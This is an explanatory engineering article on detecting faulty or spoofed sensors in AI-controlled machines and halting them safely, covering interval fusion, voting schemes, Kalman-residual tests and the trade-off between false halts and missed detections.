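# Detecting spoofed or failed sensors and halting an AI-controlled machine safely: methods and the cost of false halts

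## Sensor faults, spoofing and halts: the basic ideas

Many robots, vehicles, drones and industrial machines run artificial intelligence on their own hardware and act on readings from their sensors. A sensor can give a false reading because it has broken or because someone is deliberately feeding it a false signal (spoofing). The machine may then drive into a person or a shelf without its software detecting anything unusual. One protection is a separate, simpler component that compares the readings with one another, or with what the machine's commands should have produced, and halts the machine when the disagreement exceeds a set limit. It is hard to set that limit low enough to catch real danger without repeatedly stopping healthy machines.

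An edge AI system is a machine whose AI runs on board and that can act without a remote computer. In guidance that took effect in July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security defines the term a little more loosely, as inference and decision-making "on or near the device", because many such machines still rely on the cloud for updates or as a fallback. The enforcement layer is a simpler component that checks readings or commands and can override the AI or halt the machine. It is kept separate because a false reading that misleads the AI will probably also mislead a check built into the same software. The Centre therefore asks organizations to confirm that, wherever AI interacts with physical equipment, there is a safe fallback that does not depend on the AI.

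### One disagreement, several causes

Suppose a driverless vehicle carries pallets through a warehouse. An encoder on one wheel counts rotations, and the software converts the count into a speed of 1.5 m/s. The vehicle also has a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software estimates how far the vehicle has moved by matching each lidar scan against the previous one. The scans show no movement, so at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

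The wheels may be slipping, turning at the equivalent of 1.5 m/s while the vehicle is jammed against a rack or standing still on an oil patch. Both sensors work, but the vehicle's speed is wrongly inferred from the wheel rotation. *Mobile Robot Localization via Indoor Positioning System and Odometry Fusion* (2025) defines slippage as a discrepancy between the robot's actual velocity and the velocity from its encoder. An experiment in *Tightly-coupled Monocular Visual-odometric SLAM using Wheels and a MEMS Gyroscope* (2018) created nearly the same situation by holding a small robot still partway through a drive while its wheels kept spinning, then letting it drive on. Slip counts as a mechanical failure, meaning a fault in the moving machine that shows up as readings inconsistent with the commands.

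The encoder may instead have broken. If its output froze at 1.5 m/s just before the vehicle stopped for a pedestrian, the software will keep receiving 1.5 m/s while the vehicle is at rest.

A blocked lidar is more worrying, because in this case the vehicle is actually travelling at 1.5 m/s. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list dirt, mud and ice on the optical window among the causes of lidar obstruction. Ice on the window moves with the vehicle, so any echoes from it stay at the same distance from scan to scan, as echoes from walls do when a vehicle is parked.

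The vehicle is also moving if someone is spoofing the lidar, which means deliberately making it report something false but plausible. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed in *D-SLAMSpoof* that an outside laser can corrupt lidar-based position estimates even indoors and in cities, where the many distinct surfaces had seemed to make those estimates hard to disturb. Their defence compares the lidar-derived speed with the speed from wheel and inertial sensors, partly to catch "unnatural stops" in the lidar estimate, like the one in the warehouse example.

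Even a clean lidar that isn't being spoofed can produce successive scans that look much alike between two long blank walls, however fast the vehicle is moving.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has terms for what is going on, which Possenti and colleagues set out. A fault is the abnormal condition, such as the ice. An error is the resulting gap between the measured value and the correct one. A failure is the loss of intended behaviour, for instance a vehicle that does not brake. A consistency check works on errors: it establishes that some value is wrong and leaves the ice undiscovered. (Many authors, Possenti and colleagues among them, use "fault" more broadly, and in ordinary usage a sensor fault is simply an unintended wrong reading.)

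No fixed ranking of the sensors holds in all conditions. Trusting the lidar works well when wheels slip. *Learning Wheel Motion Uncertainty for Degeneracy-Aware LiDAR-Inertial Odometry on Quadrupedal Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026) reports tests in which a robot slid on a plastic sack, strained against a tether and was kicked so that its wheels left the floor. Adding lidar reduced its position error from 0.64–1.44 m to 0.06–0.22 m. But the same system relied on its wheel readings where the surroundings gave the lidar little to match. *Do We Still Need to Work on Odometry for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that a wheel encoder and a gyroscope alone outperformed some methods that observe the surroundings, with a tiny fraction of the computation, until the wheels slipped. Combining the sensors' readings doesn't solve the problem either, because fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying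 it, as Possenti and colleagues point out.

*Robust Odometry using Sensor Consensus Analysis* (2018) reports data from a German high-speed train in which two sources of error combined. One wheel encoder was miscalibrated and read high throughout. Wheel slip gradually added more error, implying accelerations that the train could really have achieved. A filter that looks for isolated, impossible values would have detected little of this error.

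This ambiguity already exists in commercial warehouse robots. MiR's *Overspeed detection*, a manual page for a pallet-carrying robot, lists steep slopes, slippery floors, hardware errors and unstable or badly distributed loads as causes of the same protective stop. After the robot stops, a person has to clear the error and press Restart.

### Why the check runs on board

At 1.5 m/s, the vehicle travels 15 cm in a tenth of a second and 1.5 m for every second that a wireless link is down. Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025) argue in *3D Guard-Layer* that relying on the cloud for security adds delay when a machine needs to respond quickly, and propose putting a guard layer beside the AI chip. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says that autonomous systems may act faster than humans can intervene, and that local protections should keep working when cloud services are unavailable.

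Sen and Dasgupta (2026) note in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that edge devices often stand where strangers can reach them and tamper with them. An on-board enforcement layer in the same housing is exposed too. The Canadian guidance gives the example of an attacker who raises a pressure alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch, so that the rule still runs but no longer protects anybody.

### How sensors go wrong by themselves

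Engineers sort sensor faults by the shape of the wrong signal. Five shapes cover most of what a check has to deal with:

- A bias is a constant offset: a distance sensor reads 5 cm too far at every range.
- Drift is an error that grows slowly: the turning rate from a gyroscope creeps upward as the unit warms over a shift.
- A frozen value stays constant when it should change: the encoder still gives 1.5 m/s after the vehicle has stopped.
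- A spike is a brief, violent jump: one speed sample of 9 m/s among neighbours of 1.5 m/s.
- A dropout is a loss of signal: a loose cable cuts off the lidar for half a second.

Papers don't always use the terms in this list the same way. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes bias from drift as above, and adds that a bias may result from earlier drift. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses "drift" for a constant offset. Anyone comparing detection rates across papers therefore has to check which faults were injected in each.

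Some fault shapes are also easier to detect than others. A spike or a dropout is easy to see in a single channel, but a frozen value may not be. *Tureis* (2026), which deals with sensors in smart homes, notes that the stuck value can lie inside the expected operating range. An encoder frozen at 1.5 m/s, for example, appears to work normally as long as the vehicle holds that speed. Bias and slow drift can usually be detected only by comparing the sensor's readings with another source of information, which is the main reason to cross-check sensors.

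### Jamming, spoofing and the adversary who adapts

An attacker can jam a sensor by drowning out the genuine signal, or spoof it by replacing or adding to that signal with a false one that the receiver treats as genuine. According to the survey *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a bright source at a lidar's own wavelength can blind it in the direction of the source, whereas a spoofer projects laser signals that register as objects. Jamming looks much like a dropout to the enforcement layer, so a rule such as "no scan, no driving" deals with it. That rule doesn't catch a spoofed scan, which arrives on time and in the right format.

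Aviation has the most official experience with the difference between jamming and spoofing. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes jamming of satellite navigation as typically immediate and noticeable to the crew, because the systems stop receiving signals. EASA rates spoofing as the greater safety risk because it is harder to detect. Crews can still confuse the two, since no alert distinguishes them and some of their side effects are similar.

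The reference sensor may also be open to attack. Nagata and colleagues rely on wheel and inertial sensors because false laser points don't affect them. But *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) reports that sound waves can induce errors in inertial sensors. An attacker who can both create false laser points and induce these errors has a much better chance of making the false readings agree.

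Unlike a random fault such as icing, an adversary may know where the alarm threshold lies and can shape the false readings to keep the detector's score below it. Engineers call this a stealthy attack. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) compares random and tailored manipulations using recorded data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Random corruptions of one or two channels raised an alarm in about 96% of cases, compared with about 49% for manipulations tailored to change a particular prediction about the rig's condition while disturbing the detector as little as possible.

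The tailored manipulations made a prediction falsely reassuring in only about 12 to 17% of cases, and the attacker had full access to the models. Part of the weakness came from the detector's design, which monitored eight combinations of 85 signal features. Chebolu and colleagues audited pairings of a prediction with one to four compromised channels. In 64.7% of these pairings, small changes existed that would shift the prediction while leaving the detector's output unchanged, to a first approximation. When the detector monitored all 85 features, no such changes existed. The result shows that a high score against random faults is poor evidence of security against spoofing, but it does not show that detectors generally fail against clever attackers.

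Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) assumes perfect knowledge of the machine's dynamics, its controller and the alarm threshold. Nagata and colleagues assume only that the attacker knows the route and the lidar's specifications. The stronger assumption is useful for guarantees, because a defence that works against an attacker with perfect knowledge also works against weaker attackers. It is far too pessimistic for estimating how likely an attack is in a real warehouse.

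A check that detects bad sensor data often cannot tell a fault from an attack. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), on industrial control systems, found that most methods for detecting sensor attacks did not distinguish them from faulty measurements. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) still treats separating the two as a problem to solve, and *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) warns that an attacker can imitate a fault and so provoke the wrong remedy. The distinction matters little for the initial halt, since a vehicle that cannot trust its lidar should probably stop whatever the reason, but it matters when the vehicle is restarted. If a technician wipes the lidar window, finds nothing else wrong and restarts the vehicle, it may drive straight back into the attack.

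An attacker may also want to trigger the safety system. EASA reports that interference with satellite navigation has set off false "pull up" terrain warnings, some of which led crews into steep, uncoordinated climbs. An attacker could similarly stop a warehouse's whole fleet of vehicles without physical access to any of them.

### Four outcomes, and who pays

Once the enforcement layer has decided, the result depends on a fact that it cannot observe directly, namely whether continuing would have been safe.

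| | Continuing was unsafe | Continuing was safe |
|---|---|---|
| The machine halts | Correct halt: the operator loses working time, and people nearby escape harm | False halt: the operator loses working time for nothing, and staff or passengers wait |
| The machine continues | Missed detection: people nearby may suffer injury, and the operator faces damage and liability | Correct continuation: the operator pays only for the sensors and the check |

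A false halt, which the process industries call a spurious trip, stops a machine that would have carried on harmlessly. It can happen even when the detection is correct. If a wheel slips briefly on a wet patch, the check correctly detects that the readings disagree, but the halt is false if the vehicle would have continued safely. Better detection alone therefore does not remove false halts, because someone also has to decide which disagreements are dangerous.

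SICK, a maker of safety laser scanners, describes such a decision in the manual for its S300 model. The scanner compares the speeds from two encoders on the vehicle and locks the system into a safe state if they differ for too long. Between 10 and 30 cm/s, it tolerates a difference for at most 60 seconds. Below 10 cm/s, it never shuts the vehicle down for this reason, however long the difference lasts. SICK accepts a faulty encoder at that speed in exchange for fewer halts. This judgement is based on harm rather than on the sensors, and it is reasonable when a slow vehicle can do less harm.

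The operator loses deliveries with every false halt, while the worst harm from a missed detection falls on a worker or passer-by who had no say in the threshold. Operators therefore have a motive to loosen the check, and liability and regulation only partly offset that motive.

Stopping is not always safe. Hard braking can topple a load or cause a rear-end collision, and a vehicle that stops across a fire exit blocks an escape route. Some machines cannot simply stop; a drone, for example, falls if it cuts its motors.

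Six kinds of evidence bear on how to balance missed detections against false halts. Mathematical analysis can prove what a given type of check will never detect and how often a healthy machine will trigger it, provided that the assumptions about noise and attackers hold. Engineering standards set out what a halt must achieve, but they document accepted practice without demonstrating that it works. Experiments measure detection and false alarms directly, but only on a handful of machines and against attacks that the experimenters thought of. Accident investigations are the only source that traces the full chain from a wrong reading to an injury, but they provide little information about frequency and don't cover halts that prevented an accident. Service records do give frequencies and costs, although it is seldom clear from a log entry whether the machine could safely have carried on. Studies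 of people are the only way to learn how operators respond to repeated needless halts, though volunteers in a simulator may not behave like a crew at the end of a shift.

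## What analysis shows about comparing sensors with one another

The simplest checks need only one sensor. A range limit rejects values that the sensor or the machine cannot produce. Many industrial sensors send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a current of zero means a fault such as a broken wire, not a reading of zero. *Solutions for problems* (Rausand and Lundteigen, 2017) gives a current outside that band as an example of a dangerous failure that the system can detect by itself. A rate-of-change limit rejects impossible jumps. If the warehouse vehicle cannot speed up or brake at more than 2 m/s², its speed cannot change by more than 0.2 m/s in a tenth of a second, so a jump from 1.5 to 9 m/s in that time must be false.

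Engineers call these plausibility limits. They require almost no resources and rarely stop a healthy machine if they match what it can physically do. But both fail to detect an encoder frozen at 1.5 m/s, a slow drift, or any spoofed speed that changes no faster than the vehicle could.

### Two sensors, then three

A second sensor exposes the frozen encoder once the vehicle's true speed has moved far enough from 1.5 m/s. Suppose the encoder is accurate to within 0.1 m/s and the lidar-derived speed to within 0.15 m/s. While both work, their readings can differ by at most 0.25 m/s, so a larger gap proves that at least one is wrong. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents an attack detector built on this pairwise test.

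A gap between two sensors' readings doesn't show which sensor is wrong. That matters less for halting than for steering, because the enforcement layer can stop the vehicle without identifying the faulty one. But a fault in either sensor then stops the vehicle, even if the other still works.

A third sensor can show which of two disagreeing sensors is faulty. If two of the three agree, the third disagrees, and only one can be faulty, then the third is the faulty one. More generally, a majority vote among n sensors gives the right answer with up to f of them faulty if n is at least 2f + 1. The three-sensor case assumes that only one sensor can be faulty, which cannot be confirmed from the readings alone. Two sensors that go wrong in the same way will outvote a good one, as two frozen sensors did in an airliner accident.

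### Marzullo's interval fusion

Working sensors never agree exactly, so a vote needs a definition of agreement. Marzullo (1990) supplied one in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*. Each sensor reports an interval instead of a single number, and a working sensor's interval always contains the true value. The designer chooses f, the largest number of sensors that could be faulty at once. The algorithm then finds the smallest and largest values that lie in at least n − f of the n intervals.

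For example, three sensors might measure a machine's speed, with at most one assumed to be faulty (f = 1). The encoder gives 1.4–1.6 m/s, the lidar 1.5–1.8 m/s, and a radar pointed at the floor 1.9–2.1 m/s. The algorithm looks for values that at least two of these intervals share.

1. Sort the six end points: 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1.
2. Go up the list from the bottom, adding one to a count at each lower end and subtracting one after each upper end. The count first reaches two at 1.5, which becomes the lower end of the result.
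3. Go down from the top in the same way, adding one at each upper end and subtracting one after each lower end. The count first reaches two at 1.6, which becomes the upper end.
4. The fused interval is 1.5–1.6 m/s. The radar's interval does not touch it, so the radar is faulty.

If at most one sensor is faulty, the true speed must lie in the fused interval, because the intervals from at least two working sensors contain it. In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) checked this argument with a theorem prover.

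Suppose that the radar gives 1.7–1.9 instead. The encoder and the lidar share 1.5–1.6, while the lidar and the radar share 1.7–1.8. The encoder and the radar do not overlap, so one of them is faulty, but the readings are not enough to tell which. The fused interval must cover both possibilities, so it runs from 1.5 to 1.8.

Rushby points out that when the lower end of the radar's interval moves from 1.81 to 1.80, the upper end of the result jumps from 1.6 to 1.8, which could jolt the machine's controls. He prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, which takes the (f + 1)th largest lower end and the (f + 1)th smallest upper end. Its result is steadier because it gives 1.5–1.8 in both cases, but it is less precise in the first.

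Whether the machine halts depends on the width of the fused interval. The system in Ivanov, Pajic and Lee's *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* raises a flag whenever that interval contains any unsafe value. Suppose the vehicle's speed limit is 1.7 m/s, its true speed is 1.55 m/s and an attacker controls the radar. If the radar reports 1.9–2.1 m/s, the enforcement layer identifies it as faulty and the vehicle drives on. A less exaggerated report of 1.7–1.9 m/s does more damage, because the fused interval then reaches 1.8 m/s and the vehicle halts unnecessarily.

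Ivanov and colleagues assume this attacker, who widens the result to make the machine appear unsafe while staying undetected. They find that designers should protect the most precise sensors first, since in the worst case an attacker gains nothing from compromising the least precise ones. Having the precise sensors transmit first on a shared data bus also helps, because an attacker who controls one of them then sees fewer of the other readings before choosing a false one. Marzullo accepted some needless action even without an attacker. In his example, a relief valve opens if any pressure in the interval is too high, so it will sometimes open unnecessarily.

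The number of faulty sensors the method tolerates depends on how narrow the fused interval must be. The interval contains the true value for any choice of f, provided that no more than f sensors are faulty, but if half or more are faulty, there is no limit on its width. If fewer than half are faulty, it is no wider than the interval of at least one sensor, though that sensor may be faulty. If fewer than a third are faulty, it is no wider than the interval of at least one working sensor.

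Tolerating one faulty sensor therefore takes three sensors if the software can reject implausibly wide intervals, and four if it can't. For example, if the radar reports 0–3 m/s, the fused interval becomes 1.4–1.8 m/s, which is wider than the encoder's or the lidar's. Sensors that signal their own failures are much easier to handle, because the software can drop them and needs only one working sensor.

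The limit of one half also appears in methods that don't use intervals. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) scores every group of N − q sensors, where q is the number under attack, by the largest gap between the group's average and any member. The method can be used without knowing how noisy the sensors are, but it works only if the attacker controls fewer than half of them.

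### Voting on the halt

In many safety systems, each sensor signals for a halt based on its own reading alone, and a K-out-of-N rule stops the machine when at least K of the N sensors signal. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, state that such a rule still works correctly when up to N − K sensors fail to signal a necessary halt, or when up to K − 1 signal an unnecessary one. One-out-of-two therefore tolerates one silent failure but no false signals, two-out-of-two tolerates one false signal but no silent failures, and two-out-of-three tolerates one of either.

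Such a system has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the average chance that it cannot halt the machine at a given moment, and a spurious trip rate (STR), which is the expected number of false halts a year. The formulas for PFD and STR divide failures into independent ones and common-cause ones, in which a single cause makes several sensors wrong together, and β is the share of failures that are common-cause.

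Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, a lecture summary, gives the first formula:

PFD ≈ C(N, m) × [(1 − β)λτ]ᵐ / (m + 1) + βλτ/2, where m = N − K + 1

Here λ is the yearly rate of dangerous undetected failures, which leave a sensor unable to trigger a halt, and τ is the time between tests in years. The number of sensors that must fail this way to prevent the vote from triggering a halt is m, and C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m sensors from N. For a single sensor the formula reduces to λτ/2, because a failure occurs on average halfway between tests and stays hidden until the next test.

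The second formula comes from Lundteigen and Rausand:

STR ≈ N × C(N − 1, K − 1) × [(1 − β)s]ᴷ × rᴷ⁻¹ + βs

Here s is the yearly rate of spurious signals from one sensor and r is the repair time in years. Independent failures cause a false halt when one sensor wrongly signals for a halt while K − 1 others are already doing so and awaiting repair. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, reaches the same result more simply by noting that a K-out-of-N system avoids a false halt as long as N − K + 1 sensors give no spurious signal. Engineers can therefore adapt the formulas they already use for dangerous failures.

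Suppose each sensor has 0.02 dangerous undetected failures and 0.1 spurious signals a year, and 5% of failures have a common cause. The operator tests the sensors yearly and repairs a faulty one in 8 hours, or 0.0009 years. For two-out-of-three, m is 2. The probability of failure on demand has an independent part of 3 × 0.019² / 3 = 0.00036 and a common-cause part of 0.05 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.0005. The false-halt rate has an independent part of 6 × 0.095² × 0.0009, or about 0.00005 a year, and a common-cause part of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 a year.

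| Rule | Failure on demand | Part due to common cause | False halts a year | Part due to common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | – | 0.1 | – |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.0195 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

(Ye's simpler formula for one-out-of-two gives 0.2 false halts. The figure of 0.195 counts a common cause that triggers both sensors as one halt instead of two.)

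With one-out-of-two, the system is about 16 times less likely to fail when needed than with a single sensor, but false halts almost double. In a fleet of 100 vehicles, they would rise from 10 to nearly 20 a year. Two-out-of-two almost eliminates false halts but doubles the chance of missing a danger. Two-out-of-three needs two more sensors than the single-sensor system, and it reduces both false halts and the chance of missing a danger by a factor of more than ten.

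Where redundancy has made independent failures rare, most of the remaining failures have a common cause. Common causes account for about four-fifths of the failure on demand in one-out-of-two, well over half in two-out-of-three, and about 99% or more of the false halts in both designs that require two votes. If all failures were independent, two-out-of-three would produce a false halt about once in 18,000 years. If 5% of failures share a common cause, it produces one about every 200 years. A larger solved example by Rausand and Lundteigen shows the same pattern: with four pressure sensors and a two-out-of-four rule, independent failures cause only about one in 5,000 false halts.

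Adding sensors soon stops helping. A fourth sensor, with two votes still required, would lower the probability of failure on demand from 0.0009 to 0.0005, but further sensors could not lower it any more, because the term βλτ/2 does not depend on the number of sensors. Repair time has little effect on false halts. Repairs that took a week would add only about 0.001 false halts a year to a two-out-of-three system.

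These figures are approximate because the formulas assume that a common cause disables every sensor at once. Under that assumption, two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three both produce 0.005 false halts a year. Vatn describes a refinement by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, in which a common cause may disable two sensors and spare the third. Since three sensors form three pairs that can fail together, the refinement doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three. This raises its false halts to 0.01 a year and its probability of failure on demand to about 0.0014.

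Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the same β need not apply to both kinds of failure, because the causes can differ. For example, leaking hydraulic fluid can close a valve needlessly, while debris can jam it open. The formulas are also still in dispute. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) reports weaknesses in the existing ones and proposes replacements, and Ye finds an error in a widely used industry report.

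Failure on demand also suits equipment that has to act less than about once a year. People step in front of a warehouse vehicle far more often, so a hidden failure will probably endanger someone long before the yearly test. The number of dangerous system failures a year is then a better measure. Vatn's formula for it, without SINTEF's correction, gives the same ranking as failure on demand, with 0.02 for one sensor, 0.0014 for one-out-of-two, 0.039 for two-out-of-two and 0.0021 for two-out-of-three.

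The calculation counts only false halts caused by sensors that misfire. Lundteigen and Rausand add a separate term for false demands, such as sunlight that sets off a fire detector or a real flame from welding. Voting prevents few of these, because every sensor may respond to the same flame. In the warehouse, a harmless wheel slip on a wet patch is a false demand. If such events are common, they will cause far more false halts than the 0.005 calculated for misfires.

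### When the sensors fail together

Vatn lists maintenance errors, design errors and excessive stress as common causes. A share of 5% may be reasonable for those, but it is far too low for some threats to three identical lidars on one mast. Freezing rain can coat all three windows, and a knock from a pallet can tilt the mast and all three lidars by the same angle. An attacker with the equipment and knowledge to spoof one lidar can probably spoof the others. In satellite navigation, a single false transmission can reach every receiver on the vehicle.

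Setting β to 1 in the formulas removes the benefit of redundancy. Two-out-of-three then has a 0.01 probability of failure on demand and 0.1 false halts a year, the same as a single sensor. Even these figures are optimistic for spoofing, because the formulas assume that failures occur at random and at a steady rate, while an attacker can choose when to act.

Comparing values catches a sensor that fails alone, but it cannot catch three lidars with the same false reading. They agree perfectly, so interval fusion will return a narrow but wrong result. Marzullo's method requires sensors that fail independently, and he concedes that such a set may be difficult to construct. Ivanov and colleagues assume that an attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors, partly because some are hard to reach. For example, it is difficult to tamper with a wheel encoder without affecting the whole wheel. This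 is a good argument for a vehicle with a lidar, an encoder and a radar, but it fails for three lidars of the same model because an attack that works on one probably works on all of them.

A designer should therefore count kinds of sensor rather than units. If two lidars and one encoder vote under a two-out-of-three rule, anyone who can spoof the lidars controls the majority. In interval fusion, f, the number of faulty sensors the method is set to tolerate, has to be at least the size of the largest group that can fail together. A vehicle with two lidars, two encoders and a radar needs f = 2, and its five sensors are just enough because f must be less than half the total.

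### Different kinds of sensor

Sensor diversity means measuring the same quantity in physically different ways. Park and colleagues list satellite navigation, wheel encoders and inertial sensors as three independent ways to measure a vehicle's speed. Marzullo notes that the measurement can be indirect, as when a pressure gauge replaces a thermometer by using the law that relates a gas's pressure to its temperature. A laser that fools a lidar does not affect a wheel encoder, and the lidar still works when wheels spinning on an oil patch make the encoder's reading wrong.

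Different kinds of sensors also disagree when nothing is wrong, partly because of timing. If the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² and the lidar's speed reading is a tenth of a second older than the encoder's, the two readings differ by 0.2 m/s even though both were right when taken. To account for this, Marzullo widens each interval by the most that the quantity could have changed since the measurement, and Ivanov and colleagues also allow for irregular sampling and imperfect synchronisation.

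Two working obstacle sensors can disagree because their fields of view differ. A lidar that scans 20 cm above the floor will miss a forklift's raised forks, which a camera at head height shows clearly. The layer has to account for the space each sensor covers before it can treat a disagreement as a fault.

Calibration errors are smaller but persistent. When wear takes 2% off a wheel's radius, the encoder overstates a speed of 1.5 m/s by about 0.03 m/s. The software must also correct for where the sensors are mounted. In a turn of about 30 degrees a second, a wheel 30 cm to one side of the lidar moves about 0.15 m/s faster or slower than the lidar does.

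Each allowance makes the check less sensitive. In the earlier example the encoder and the lidar could differ by 0.25 m/s, and allowing for the time lag raises that to 0.45 m/s. A spoofer can then shift a reading by nearly half a metre per second without exceeding the limit. Without the allowance, however, the vehicle will halt whenever it brakes hard. These halts are not independent, because they recur at the same ramp or bend on every trip, so a rate based on random failures is a poor estimate of how often they happen.

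Park and colleagues tolerate brief disagreements without widening the limits. They note that satellite navigation goes wrong in a tunnel and rough ground can upset other sensors, but that these faults soon pass. They therefore allow each sensor a maximum number of wrong readings in any window of a given length. If two sensors may each be wrong three times in any twenty readings, up to six disagreements in twenty are within the allowances, but a seventh proves that at least one sensor has exceeded its own. At ten readings a second, the seventh comes at least 0.6 seconds after the first, by which time a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s has travelled another 90 cm. Park and colleagues accept that their detector will miss an attacker who keeps within the allowance, and they add a filter that still produces a bounded interval containing the true value.

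Using different types of sensor is worth these drawbacks where spoofing or icing is a serious possibility, because three identical lidars will give matching readings when the same false signal reaches them all, whatever the limits are. Better clocks, calibration and maps of what each sensor can see will reduce the false disagreements between a lidar and an encoder, and the operator can measure these disagreements before the vehicle enters service.

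## What analysis shows about comparing readings with a prediction

Even without a second sensor, the enforcement layer can check a reading against a prediction based on the machine's own commands. If the warehouse vehicle is travelling at 1.5 m/s and its controller commands braking at 1 m/s², its speed a tenth of a second later should be about 1.4 m/s. Plausibility limits miss an encoder frozen at 1.5 m/s, but its reading would differ from this prediction.

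### The predict-and-correct cycle

Engineers often make such predictions with a Kalman filter, a method that keeps a running estimate of the speed and of how uncertain the estimate is. The filter repeats three steps at every reading:

1. Predict. Add the effect of the command to the last estimate: 1.50 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.40 m/s.
2. Compare. Subtract the prediction from the new reading. If the encoder gives 1.43 m/s, the difference is 0.03 m/s. This difference is the residual, r.
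3. Correct. Move the estimate towards the reading by a fraction K of the residual. The result is the starting point for the next prediction.

The fraction K, called the gain, depends on how the prediction's typical error compares with the sensor's. Suppose these errors have standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04 m/s. Squaring them gives the variances P = 0.0009 and R = 0.0016, and K = P / (P + R) = 0.36. The corrected estimate is then 1.40 + 0.36 × 0.03, or about 1.41 m/s. Both errors contribute to the residual, so its standard deviation σ is √(P + R) = 0.05 m/s.

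While the vehicle and its encoder work as modelled, the residuals average zero and each one is unrelated to the one before it. The tests below check for departures from that pattern.

### Three tests

A single-sample test raises an alarm when the residual, in either direction, exceeds a limit h.

The chi-squared test combines the residuals from several sensors into one score:

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, with an alarm when z > α

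Here r is the column of residuals at one moment, rᵀ is the same column written as a row, and α is the threshold. Σ is a matrix of each residual's variance and how strongly each pair varies together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. With one sensor the score is (r/σ)², so α = 25 is the same test as h = 5σ.

With two sensors, the score also depends on whether the residuals have the same sign. Suppose the lidar-derived speed is as noisy as the encoder's, and the prediction error is still 0.03 m/s. If both sensors read 0.1 m/s above the prediction, z is 5.9, but if one reads 0.1 m/s above and the other 0.1 m/s below, z is 12.5. The first score is lower because an error in the prediction would shift both residuals in the same direction. Only the second score exceeds a threshold of 11.8, which gives as many false alarms as a 3σ limit on one sensor.

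Both tests ignore earlier readings. The CUSUM, or cumulative sum, adds residuals up over time:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + rₖ − b), with an alarm when Sₖ > τ

Sₖ is the running total after reading k, and τ is the alarm threshold. The total starts at zero and returns to zero after an alarm. Subtracting the allowance b at every reading keeps ordinary noise from building up. A second total, which uses −rₖ, detects readings that are too low.

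In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), Murguia and Ruths add up z instead of r, so one total covers all the sensors. They prove that the total stays bounded if the allowance b exceeds the number of sensor readings combined in z. In their simulation, when the allowance was 5% too small, the total grew indefinitely even though nothing was wrong.

The tests give different results for the frozen encoder. As the vehicle brakes at 1 m/s², the first four residuals are 0.10, 0.16, 0.21 and 0.23 m/s. The residuals level off at 0.28 m/s because each correction pulls the estimate towards the frozen value. A limit of 5σ (0.25 m/s) raises the alarm at the sixth reading, while a limit of 6σ (0.30 m/s) never raises it. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5σ (0.025 m/s) and a threshold of 13σ (0.65 m/s) raises it at the fifth reading.

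### How often a healthy machine raises an alarm

If the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve) and each residual is independent of the last, the limit determines the false-alarm rate. About 0.27% of healthy residuals exceed 3σ. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page from a statistics software maker, gives an average of one false alarm every 370 readings. At ten readings a second, that is one every 37 seconds.

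| Limit | Healthy readings beyond it | Mean time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 1 in 370 | 37 seconds |
| 4σ | 1 in 16,000 | 26 minutes |
| 5σ | 1 in 1.7 million | 2 days |
| 6σ | 1 in 507 million | 19 months |

These times are for one sensor on one vehicle that runs continuously. A fleet of 100 such vehicles would have a false alarm about every half hour at 5σ and every six days at 6σ. Sampling 100 times a second would make false alarms ten times as frequent, if the noise were still independent.

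At a similar rate of false alarms, a CUSUM detects a small shift in the residual sooner than a fixed limit does. According to SigmaXL, a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5σ and a threshold of 5σ gives one false alarm every 465 readings and takes about 10 readings to detect a 1σ shift. The 3σ limit takes about 44 and gives slightly more false alarms. The difference is much larger when false alarms have to be rare. By a standard approximation, raising the CUSUM threshold to about 13σ gives one false alarm every two days, the same as the 5σ limit. The CUSUM then detects the 1σ shift in under three seconds, while the 5σ limit takes about 53 minutes.

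All these times are very sensitive to the assumptions. If the noise is 20% larger than the designer measured, a nominal 6σ limit becomes a 5σ limit, and false alarms come every two days instead of every 19 months.

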